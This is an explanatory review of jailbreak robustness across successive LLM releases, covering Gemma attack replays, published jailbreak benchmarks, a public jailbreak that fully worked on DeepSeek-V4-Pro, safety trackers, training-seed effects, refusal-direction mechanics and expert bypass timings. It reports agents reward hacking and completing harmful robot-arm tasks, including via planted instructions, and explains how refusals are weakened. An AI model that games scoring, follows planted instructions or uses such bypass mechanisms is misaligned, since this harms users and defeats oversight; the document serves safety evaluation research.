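The second version didn't repeat the searches, which leaves a smaller problem. The program gave relevant answers that weren't refusals a score of 0.3, so the scoring could sometimes favor keeping attacks that produced no harm. A search that rewarded only harmful answers might have found more of them, and the increase might have differed between model versions.

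### What the replayed attacks show

The second version's results are the clearest real example of how replaying old attacks can mislead a tester. Attacks found on Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model and no more than 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A tester who had only replayed them would have reported that Gemma 3 was about three times as safe as Gemma 2. The fresh search found an attack success rate of 33.7% on Gemma 3, nearly double Gemma 2's.

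Across all pairs of versions, replayed attacks got harmful responses 1.4–7.9% of the time. The attacks seem to be specific to the model they were found on, whether it was the older or the newer of the pair. Attacks found on later versions rarely worked on Gemma 1, even though Google can't have trained it to resist attacks that didn't exist yet. The low rates on newer models therefore aren't good evidence that Google fixed the weaknesses of older ones.

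Replayed attacks also did little better than plain requests, and often did worse. Plain requests succeeded 11.3% of the time on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4. Attacks from other versions succeeded 4.5–6.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 1.4–2.8% on Gemma 4. The comparison is rough because the grid weights every category equally and the set of plain requests may not. Still, an attacker would probably have had more success against these two models with plain requests than with old attack prompts.

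Replayed attacks from every source succeeded least often on Gemma 4. Attacks found on Gemma 3 succeeded on Gemma 4 2.4% of the time, so at most about 7% of the attacks that had worked on Gemma 3 carried over. Known attacks therefore mostly stop working when Gemma 4 replaces Gemma 3. The evidence that Gemma 4 is harder to attack in general comes from the fresh searches, which found working attacks in about 12% of its cells.

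### Size and modality changed too

These results don't show that Gemma 3's safety training was worse, because each version in the study was also larger than the last, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images. Mitra suspects that changing the architecture to accept images disrupted what the model had learned about refusing text requests. Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best of the four, so image input alone can't be enough to cause the problem. Mitra's other possible explanations are the mix of training data, changes in preference training, and greater ability, which gives a search more to exploit.

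Size probably didn't cause the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is larger and Li and colleagues found that larger Gemma models were safer. But size could explain some of the improvement in Gemma 4, which is more than twice as large as the Gemma 3 model in the study. Running the same search on the 27B models of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which are close in size to the 31B Gemma 4, would compare the three versions with size nearly constant.

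A model can also regress from its predecessor and still resist attacks well compared with other developers' models. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 was among the three families that resisted attacks best. Those tests used different attacks and a different judge from the Gemma study, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but a customer choosing between developers would be misled by the Gemma study alone.

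### Published attacks on Llama and GPT models

*JailMeter* (July 2026) provides the best evidence that newer releases resist jailbreaks better. It found lower success rates on newer Llama and GPT models, especially in comparisons within each family. The researchers applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful requests, ten in each of six categories, and sent the resulting 660 prompts and the original requests to all 12 models.

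A response counted as a success only if it completely answered the original request, which avoids the problem that inflated the first Gemma results. This criterion also tends to make less capable models look safer, because they often fail to follow a complicated jailbreak. Newer models are usually more capable, so we'd expect their jailbreak success rates to rise if their refusals had stayed the same. The rates fell instead, which makes the evidence for stronger refusals more convincing.

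The main weakness is where the attacks came from. When a method needed a model to attack or to help write the prompts, the researchers used Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o mini. The newer models therefore largely faced attacks developed on older ones, which would have made Gemma 3 look safer than Gemma 2. Other methods use a fixed template that favours no particular model at first, but these templates were public, and the developers of later models could train against them.

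The judge may also bias the results. It was a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained on responses from the same two older models. It agreed with human labels on 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, but all the responses in that set came from GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy on the newest models' answers is unknown.

*JailMeter* supports, with some confidence, the limited claim that a person who copies a published jailbreak will have less success with a newer Llama or GPT model. This matters in practice because many attackers do this. The paper does not establish whether a new search would also find fewer working attacks. A tester could check by running the methods that adapt to a model separately on each release.

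### Two releases from each of four families

*Same Model, Different Weakness*, from May 2026, compares successive releases from four developers using human judges. Researchers at Appen, a company that supplies training data and human ratings, reused 363 harmful scenarios from one of their earlier studies, each with a text-only version and a version with an image. The earlier study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus in English. The new one tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni in English and Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack.

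The researchers report that success rates fell in three of the four families, but they compare the older models' English results with the newer models' average across English and Spanish. The table adds the like-for-like comparison.

| Family | Older model, English | Newer model, English | Newer model, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral | 62.4% | 50.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen | 38.6% | 31.2% | 33.4% |
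| GPT | 19.2% | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| Claude | 10.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

In English alone, Pixtral's improvement shrinks from 21 points to 12, and GPT's almost disappears. The four families rank in the same order in both sets of models. The gaps between families are much larger than most of the changes within them, so for these eight models, the developer predicted safety better than the release date did.

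GPT's average barely changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5 because the success rate of text attacks fell from 30.1% to 17.7% while that of attacks with an image rose from 8.4% to 18.6%. Claude's rates moved in the same directions, from 14.3% to 11.6% for text and from 7.0% to 10.9% with an image. If we treat each scenario as a single observation, GPT's rise on image prompts is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of scenarios. Claude's is just under two, so it may be chance. The researchers suggest that Claude may have reached a floor for single-message attacks of this kind, but its average could also be flat because the fall in the text rate offset the rise in the image rate.

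Some of these changes could be due to different raters, since the older models' ratings come from the earlier study and a threshold as low as "mildly harmful" depends on the rater. The models in each pair also differ in more than release date: Pixtral Large is much bigger than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus.

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, but Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. Success rates were lower in Spanish than in English for Pixtral (32.0% versus 50.5%) and GPT-5 (11.2% versus 18.1%), about the same for Claude, and higher for Qwen (35.6% versus 31.2%). The earlier study used only English, so these data don't show whether the newer releases are safer for Spanish speakers than the older ones.

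### An old attack that worked on a new model

An old attack can still work on a new release even when the average replay rate is low. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. They sent it requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused all of them when no attack was used. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The unmodified jailbreak succeeded on 100% of the requests.

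Two attacks the team prepared for the test succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks weren't merely producing confused answers.

Replaying old attacks normally favours the newer model, so a replayed attack that succeeds every time is strong evidence that the update left a known weakness in place. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the safeguards failed to fix it. The result is weaker evidence about whether V4-Pro is safer than V3.2 overall, because the team reports no success rates for the older model and V4-Pro could resist many other attacks that used to work.

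The contrast with Gemma comes largely from how the attacks were chosen. Mitra replayed everything left in the grid, including attacks that had failed even on the original model. People share a jailbreak on social media because it works on many requests, and an attack that exploits a general feature of how a developer trains its models is more likely to survive an update. Testers should replay the best-known public jailbreaks for the old version as a separate test and report each result instead of an average, because one universal jailbreak that still works matters more than many weak ones that fail.

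Comparing a new release with the previous one takes fewer resources than any other check a developer can run before release. The developer of an open-weight model has to make this comparison before release, because they can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

### Current results from public trackers

All of these studies cover models that their developers have since replaced or soon will. For current models, the most detailed public record is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Two of its 17 benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, whether sent as single messages or over a conversation. The score is the chance that an attack succeeds on one attempt, so lower is better. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on each benchmark and keeps the test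 items private so that developers can't train on them.

| Model | Report date | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Astra and Sol come from the same OpenAI release, and Astra has the lower rate on both benchmarks. The gaps are small, so detecting them reliably takes many attempts. A tester would need about 3,500 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 1.4% and 2.3%, and about 29,000 for the biological rates. Gemini 4 Neon's rates are at least 2.9 percentage points higher than Astra's or Sol's, a gap that a much smaller test could detect.

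Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Of the 24 ranked models, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. Comparing Terra's 0.3% with Astra's 1.4% can't establish whether OpenAI's models became less safe between versions 6.1 and 6.2, because the attackers and tasks were different, and so were the models' places in OpenAI's range.

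The same caution applies to OpenAI's own comparison of successive releases. According to the blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts on cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement agrees with the adaptive tests in OpenAI's system card. But the 6.2 release includes both an Astra and a Sol, which suggests that the two names mark different lines of model, so some of the gap may come from differences between the lines rather than between versions. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with a later Sol on the same attacks would better isolate the change between versions.

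For Google's models, the tracker's biggest change between versions is in reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 62.8% of tests, compared with 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, two later siblings. Siblings can differ considerably, since Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. An agent that cheats less isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak, so these figures can't replace misuse rates for the same models.

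Gray Swan has a commercial relationship with some of the companies it ranks. According to Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, leading developers use its tests before they release a model. This lets them fix the kinds of weakness Gray Swan looks for, even if they never see the tracker's private items. A newer release might therefore improve more on the tracker than against attackers who use different methods.

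A second tracker helps check whether a release has improved by refusing more of everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The index gives more weight to refusals, so a comparison of two releases needs both parts of the score. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. A new closed model could therefore score better because of a better filter rather than a change in the model itself, which is not possible for open-weight models.

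Filters can also change without a new release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which describes a tracker of refusals in biology, reports that models' scores change from one day to the next, probably because developers keep adjusting the safeguards around them. If a tracker tests the old release in June and the new one in November, the difference between their scores includes the effect of five months of adjustments. Testing both releases on the same day avoids this if the developer still offers the old one. The UK AI Security Institute has also compared successive releases of hosted systems by how many hours experts need to break them.

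## Tracing a difference to the safety training, the base model or chance

Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the safety training. The same is true of most pairs of published models, and a filter or a judge can also cause a difference in results. Developers need to know the cause to choose the right remedy, since more safety data won't fix a bad result that came from the judge.

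Li and colleagues ranked 32 models and suggest that the gaps between model families may reflect how much each developer has invested in safety research. They also read the lower attack success rates of Alibaba's newer Qwen models as a possible sign of growing commitment to safety. Both readings could be right, but the models differ in many other ways that could also explain these results.

### Failing at a harmful task without refusing it

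A model that is too weak to carry out a harmful request looks safe if the tester counts only successful attacks. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave three OpenAI models control of a simulated robot arm and set 36 tasks that could end in harm. In some tasks the user asked for harm outright, in some the user hadn't noticed a danger, and in others a third party had planted instructions in an email or file. Human annotators labelled each run as a successful attack, a refusal, or a failed attempt.

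None of the models refused a task. GPT-6 Astra reached the harmful outcome in 72% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort, so the whole gap came from how often its attempts succeeded. Recording only successes would have made Astra look safer when it reasons less.

Recording refusals and failed attempts separately splits the attack success rate into two parts:

$$\text{attack success rate} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{completion rate}$$

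The completion rate is the share of attempted requests that the model carries out. Suppose an old version refuses 40% of requests and completes half of the rest, while a new version refuses 60% and completes 90% of the rest. The attack success rate rises from 30% to 36%, so an attacker gets more from the new version even though its safety training has improved.

A tester can measure ability separately by sending harmless tasks of similar difficulty through the same jailbreaks. If a model also fails most of those, its low attack success rate is weak evidence that it refuses harmful requests. However, ability alone doesn't explain how often attacks succeed. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models that produced better work also gave in to more attacks. But in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), the small Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted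 every attack, as did two larger models, while GPT-4o mini failed 48% of the time.

### Chance in pretraining changes which jailbreaks work

Pretraining starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so training the same model twice would produce two different networks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang and colleagues tested whether two such networks break on the same jailbreaks after the same safety training.

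Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models built from 25 data recipes. Each recipe is a mix of text sources and filtering rules, and the collection includes three pretraining runs of each recipe with different seeds. The models are small, with 1 billion weights. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 chat models. They then collected 20 responses from every chat model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, about 9.6 million in all. A judge model, WildGuard, labelled each response as a refusal or not, which gave every chat model a non-refusal rate on every prompt.

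If two models break on the same prompts, their non-refusal rates will rise and fall together across the 3,212 prompts. The correlation between the two sets of rates measures this. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. But 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. The researchers removed this noise with a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

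$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\, \rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the measured correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. To find a model's reliability, the researchers correlated the rates from its odd-numbered responses with those from its even-numbered ones. If the halves correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full set is $2h/(1+h)$, which is higher than $h$ because the full set has twice as many responses as each half.

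For one recipe, the measured correlation averaged 0.930 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models from different runs. The reliabilities were close to 0.945, so the corrected correlations are $0.930/0.945 = 0.98$ and $0.767/0.945 = 0.81$.

The table gives the averages over all 25 recipes. A prompt "almost always works" on a model if at most 10% of the responses to it are refusals.

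| | Same pretraining run, new post-training seed | New pretraining run, same data | New pretraining run, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| A prompt that almost always works on one model does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| One template's lead of 10–20 points over another reverses on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Most of the change comes from a new pretraining run, and new data adds little. This held for every recipe, in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and with a different public set of safety examples.

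The best attack on one model is often not the best on another. Among 91 templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The list of prompts that break a model can also identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues used these lists to match each of 75 models to the other model from the same run, and were right every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were still right 98% of the time.

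Reusing the seed doesn't reproduce the same model. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with the originals and with each other. In a separate test, runs that started from identical weights had diverged after one training step because of rounding differences in the hardware. A developer who wants the next version to have the same weak points, so that old test results still apply, has to keep the base model itself.

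Given these results, if two versions share a base model and different jailbreaks work on them, the post-training is the likely cause. But if the developer pretrained the new version from scratch, the working jailbreaks would probably have changed even with identical safety training.

Chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the Gemma replays. In Chang and colleagues' models, the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model retrained on the same data. Attacks found on Gemma 2 worked only about a third as often on Gemma 3. The comparison isn't exact, because the Gemma attacks were found by searching against one model and so fit it more closely than public jailbreak prompts do.

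### Why the average rate depends more on the data

The data recipe has little influence on which prompts a model fails to refuse, but a good deal on how many. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the models' average non-refusal rates to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe's share.

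An average and a correlation respond to different kinds of change. If new data makes every prompt five points more likely to work, the average rises but the correlation stays at 1, because the same prompts are still the strongest. If a new pretraining run makes half the prompts 20 points more likely to work and the other half 20 points less likely, the average stays the same but the correlation falls. Differences between runs seem to be mostly of this second kind, so they partly cancel out in the average.

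In one of the study's experiments, the researchers strengthened an internal signal linked to refusal in a real model, by the same amount on every prompt. The average non-refusal rate fell from 48.4% to 21.4%, but the prompts' new rates still correlated at 0.869 with their old ones. Pretraining again on the same data altered the list of working prompts more than this change did, even though this change more than halved the average rate.

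The cancellation is only partial, so one model per recipe is still too few to compare averages reliably. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the order found with all six models per recipe. A single model's average rate estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points. The difference between two single models therefore has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so even a nine-point gap could be due to chance in training. Using three base models per recipe reduces the standard error of each recipe's average to 1.99 points.

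Sending more prompts doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance in training. The confidence intervals in most published comparisons cover the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses, with each model taken as fixed. That is correct for a customer choosing between two finished products but wrong for a claim that one training method or data mix is safer than another, because training the models again could reverse the result.

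The study's main weakness is its judge, WildGuard. Two of the researchers labelled 400 responses from the 150 models by hand and found that WildGuard had identified nearly all of the real non-refusals, but only about 53% of the responses it classified as non-refusals actually were. Correcting for its errors lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The standard errors above are based on WildGuard's inflated rates.

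The judge's errors could also have exaggerated the main finding. Models from the same pretraining run tend to write very similar responses, so the judge may make the same mistakes on them and make the models look more alike than they are. To check, the two researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts. By their labels, the correlation was 0.635 between models from the same run and 0.479 between models from different runs. Both figures are low because they rest on three responses per prompt and are not corrected for noise. The gap between them is 0.156, compared with 0.203 by the judge's labels. The 95% interval for the smaller gap runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the finding holds but its true size is uncertain.

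Nobody has repeated the experiment on large models. The models tested all come from one collection and went through one style of post-training, and chance might matter more or less in models a hundred times the size. Repeating the experiment at that scale would take a lot of computing, since a single pretraining run of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 15,000 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The experiment also measured refusals rather than harmful help, so the results don't show how often an attacker would have got anything useful.

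### Designs that isolate a cause

The table lists four comparisons that come close to changing only one thing, and what a tester can conclude from each.

| Comparison | What a gap shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One base model, two kinds of safety training | The safety training made the difference on this base model | Whether it would do the same on another |
| One kind of safety training, several base models | The base model made the difference | Whether its data, its size or chance was responsible |
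| One model, filters on and off | The filters' contribution | How the filters would cope with attacks designed to evade them |
| The same training, repeated with new seeds | How large a gap chance can produce | What causes any larger gap |

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, combined the first two comparisons. They trained each of three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating good responses, by imitating responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and by preference training. Each cell below shows the attack success rate on 420 harmful prompts, then the share of 250 harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the model refused.

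| Base model | Before safety training | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% / 6.0% | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1% / 0.4% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% / 17.2% | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Each row compares kinds of safety training on one base model. Adding reasoning to the responses that the models learn to imitate lowered both the attack success rate and over-refusal on all three base models. But on a second set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts, it barely changed the attack success rate for Llama (from 47.8% to 45.3%) or Qwen (from 35.3% to 36.6%), so the benefit depends heavily on which attacks are used.

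It is harder to tell why preference training succeeded. It needs pairs of responses, so the researchers used 11,179 prompts for it instead of the 20,000 they used for imitation, with a different mix of harmful and harmless requests. These differences in the data may explain part of the improvement. The researchers' confidence intervals also account only for the choice of prompts, not for random variation between training runs.

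Each column compares base models given the same safety training. After imitation training, Llama had an attack success rate of 34.3% and Qwen 7.4%, although the examples and training settings were the same. A tester who saw only the finished models might have credited Alibaba with better safety training, though the researchers had done the safety training for both. Qwen already had the lower rate before this training. The two base models differ in architecture, data and developer, so the comparison can't show which property of the base model mattered.

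Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, compared base models that differed only in a small amount of training text. They made six copies of one partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or text about harmful requests and how to correct unsafe answers. All six then went through the same post-training.

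After training on worked examples, the six copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Preference training on general-purpose data then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the copy that had finished on web pages, but by only 24.0 in the copy that had finished on safety text. The gap was much larger than the variation between three post-training seeds, and it also appeared in a second family of models. It depended on the safety text coming last, and it nearly vanished in a copy of the model that had already seen about 4 trillion tokens. The effect may therefore be small in commercial models unless the developer uses much more safety text.

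So two versions can pass the same safety test and still lose different amounts of resistance in later training. This matters most for a customer who plans to fine-tune one of them. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found a similar effect in models trained to reflect on whether their text was safe. Further fine-tuning quickly erased the habit if the models had learned it only in post-training, but it lasted better if pretraining had included it too.

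A filter can hide most of a gap between two models. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten attacks on models without filters, then measured how often the attacks got past various filters. AutoDAN succeeded on 98% of requests with Mistral 7B and 6% with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard, which checked both prompts and responses, let through 13% of the attacks on Mistral. With that filter, the success rate on Mistral could be at most 13%, so the gap between the two models would shrink from 92 points to at most 13.

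The exact figure isn't available, because the 13% includes attacks that got past the filter but failed on the model. To get that figure, a tester has to record whether each prompt got past the filter and whether the response to it was harmful. The attackers also hadn't designed these attacks to evade the filter, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

Outsiders can seldom make these comparisons with commercial models, because they can't retrain the models or turn off their filters. They can still test whether a gap comes from the judge's errors, by labelling each model's responses by hand, or from a difference in ability, by sending harmless tasks through the same jailbreaks. If a gap remains between open-weight models, which have no hidden filter, it could come from the safety training, the rest of the training or chance. An outsider can then say that one model resists these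 attacks better than the other, but not that its developer has a better method of safety training.

### Why refusals are fragile

In 2024, researchers proposed two influential explanations for why small changes to a prompt or a model can defeat a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) summarises both and shows their shortcomings.

The first explanation, from Qi and colleagues, is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. A chat model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. If training changes only the opening, a response that begins with an apology will continue as a refusal, but one that begins by agreeing will continue much as the base model would. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. Text that imitated a model's own reasoning raised attack success rates by 2.8–5.0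 points when placed at the end of the user's message, and by 34.6–41.4 points when placed at the start of the model's reply.

Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from how developers train models and is not a fixed limit. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful response gets longer. So the model can represent the harm throughout the response, but ordinary safety training doesn't teach it to stop. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented the training examples in stages instead of all at once. The resulting models suppressed unsafe text from the 20th to the 100th token of a response 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard preference training, and were better at resisting attacks on the opening of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trained models to write an explicit assessment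 before they answer, which moved the effect of the training from the opening apology to the assessment.

The other explanation from 2024 concerns the model's internal activity. At each step, a model's state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can look for a pattern across those numbers, called a direction, that distinguishes requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. If refusal depends so heavily on one direction, an attack only has to weaken the model's activity along it.

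*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of directions that control refusal, with up to five independent dimensions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes work that separated a signal for harmfulness from a signal for refusal. When a jailbreak succeeds, the harmfulness signal can stay strong while the refusal signal fades, so the attack doesn't always work by making the request look harmless to the model.

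In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests with missing information and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, although the directions shared a core. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. This may help explain why developers so often increase over-refusal when they reduce jailbreaks, since training that only strengthens the shared signal will do both.

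Reasoning models fit the 2024 explanations less well because they write a chain of reasoning before they reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 1,946 prompts and sampled five chains of reasoning for each, then five replies for each chain. Replies that followed the same chain agreed much more often than replies to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses. In a Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. One opening sentence could lead to compliance nearly every time, while another with almost the same meaning led to refusal every time. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

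These patterns come from prompts that the researchers chose because the outcome varied from one chain to the next. For most prompts the outcome may be settled earlier, since Ri and colleagues could predict it from the first word of the reasoning. Still, the opening sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from the same DeepSeek teacher. A weakness can therefore pass from a teacher to students in different families, so when models from different families fail on the same attack, a tester can also check whether they share a teacher.

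Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a mathematical explanation of why some jailbreaks survive safety training. In simplified form, let $u(X)$ be how harmful the model takes an input $X$ to be, and let $\phi(X)$ be the strength of its tendency to refuse. An attacker wants a small change $\Delta$ to the input that leaves the harmful meaning alone but weakens the refusal:

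$$\nabla u(X) \cdot \Delta = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \nabla \phi(X) \cdot \Delta < 0$$

Such a change exists unless refusal depends only on harmfulness, in which case the two gradients point along the same line. Chen and colleagues trace the unwanted dependence to particular parts of the network. Some of these parts' contributions vanish only under very special conditions, so removing the dependence requires other parts to cancel them out. But those other parts also produce the model's useful answers, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The proof relies on assumptions about how smoothly a model represents harm, and it treats the input as continuous numbers, whereas an attacker has to use words. It helps explain why jailbreaks persist, but it doesn't predict how many a given model will have.

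Chang and colleagues linked the refusal signal to the differences between training runs. They measured its strength on every jailbreak prompt in 72 pairs of models, each pair from two pretraining runs on the same data. On prompts where the signal was weaker in one model, that model also tended to refuse less often, with a correlation of 0.575 between the two differences. So the same safety examples produced a refusal signal in every run, but the prompts on which it was weak differed between runs.

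## Measuring a deployed service by the effort a bypass takes

Customers and regulators usually want to know whether a whole service resists attackers, whichever part of it stops them. An attacker on a hosted service has to get past filters and account controls as well as trained refusals, and the success rate of a fixed set of attacks is a poor measure of how hard that is.

A hypothetical service has three layers of defense. An input filter stops 95% of public jailbreaks, the model refuses 90% of those that reach it, and an output filter catches 90% of the harmful answers. One attack in 2,000 succeeds, so there is a 77% chance that no attack succeeds in a test of 520 requests. A rival service that is twice as easy to break would probably look just as good. But if an attacker finds one jailbreak that passes all three layers, it may work on most requests. For a well-defended service, measuring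 the effort needed to find such a universal jailbreak is therefore more useful.

Attackers also keep trying after a refusal. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average and at least once in five tries on 28.8% of requests. For the weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. If all requests had been equally likely to succeed with that model, five tries would have worked on 95% of them, so repetition doesn't help much with the harder ones. A real attacker would reword those or spread them over several messages, which Arena's test didn't allow.

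### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 trends report compares two systems released six months apart. The experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but the earlier system took 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new attack. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so comparing success rates would have shown almost no difference between the systems.

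The institute doesn't name the systems or say whether the same developer made both, so they may not be successive versions. The comparison shows how much the best safeguards improved in that time.

The institute's Xander Davies gave two more comparisons in a talk. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, called time "a pretty rough metric", and a simple calculation shows how rough. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break, and an expert has the same chance of success in every minute spent on either. The probability that one takes at least $r$ times as long as the other is

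$$\frac{2}{1+r}$$

The table applies this to the institute's timings, as if each came from a single attempt.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | 7 hours | 5% |
| One model, other harmful topics and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 6% |
| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 18% |

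A tenfold gap between two single timings could easily be due to chance. The institute has other evidence for these differences, such as which systems public attacks worked on, but a tester who has only two timings should claim very little. With five experts on each system, the average times would need to differ by a factor of only about 3.7 to be significant at the 5% level.

If the same experts attack both versions, half should start with the old one and half with the new one, because what they learn on one will help with the other. The tester should also set a time limit in advance. If the limit is 20 hours, the tester should report "more than 20 hours" for any expert who reaches it without finding a bypass, instead of leaving that expert out.

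Bypasses take more effort on some topics than on others because developers build some monitoring models for a single kind of misuse, and because topics with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying customers. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended topics, so a new version that takes hours to break on that topic may still take minutes to break on fraud. The effort also depends on access to the model, and the summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

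More capable models don't seem to be much harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The $R^2$ was 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies noted a slight positive trend, but it was far too small to explain a fortyfold difference in effort, which Davies attributed to developers' investment in safeguards. A more capable version can even be easier to attack if the developer keeps the old filter, because the attacker and the model can communicate in a language or code that the filter can't decode.

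The $R^2$ comes from a comparison across many developers' models, so it doesn't show whether ability helps within one model family. The competition also targeted agents, which face some attacks that chat models don't.

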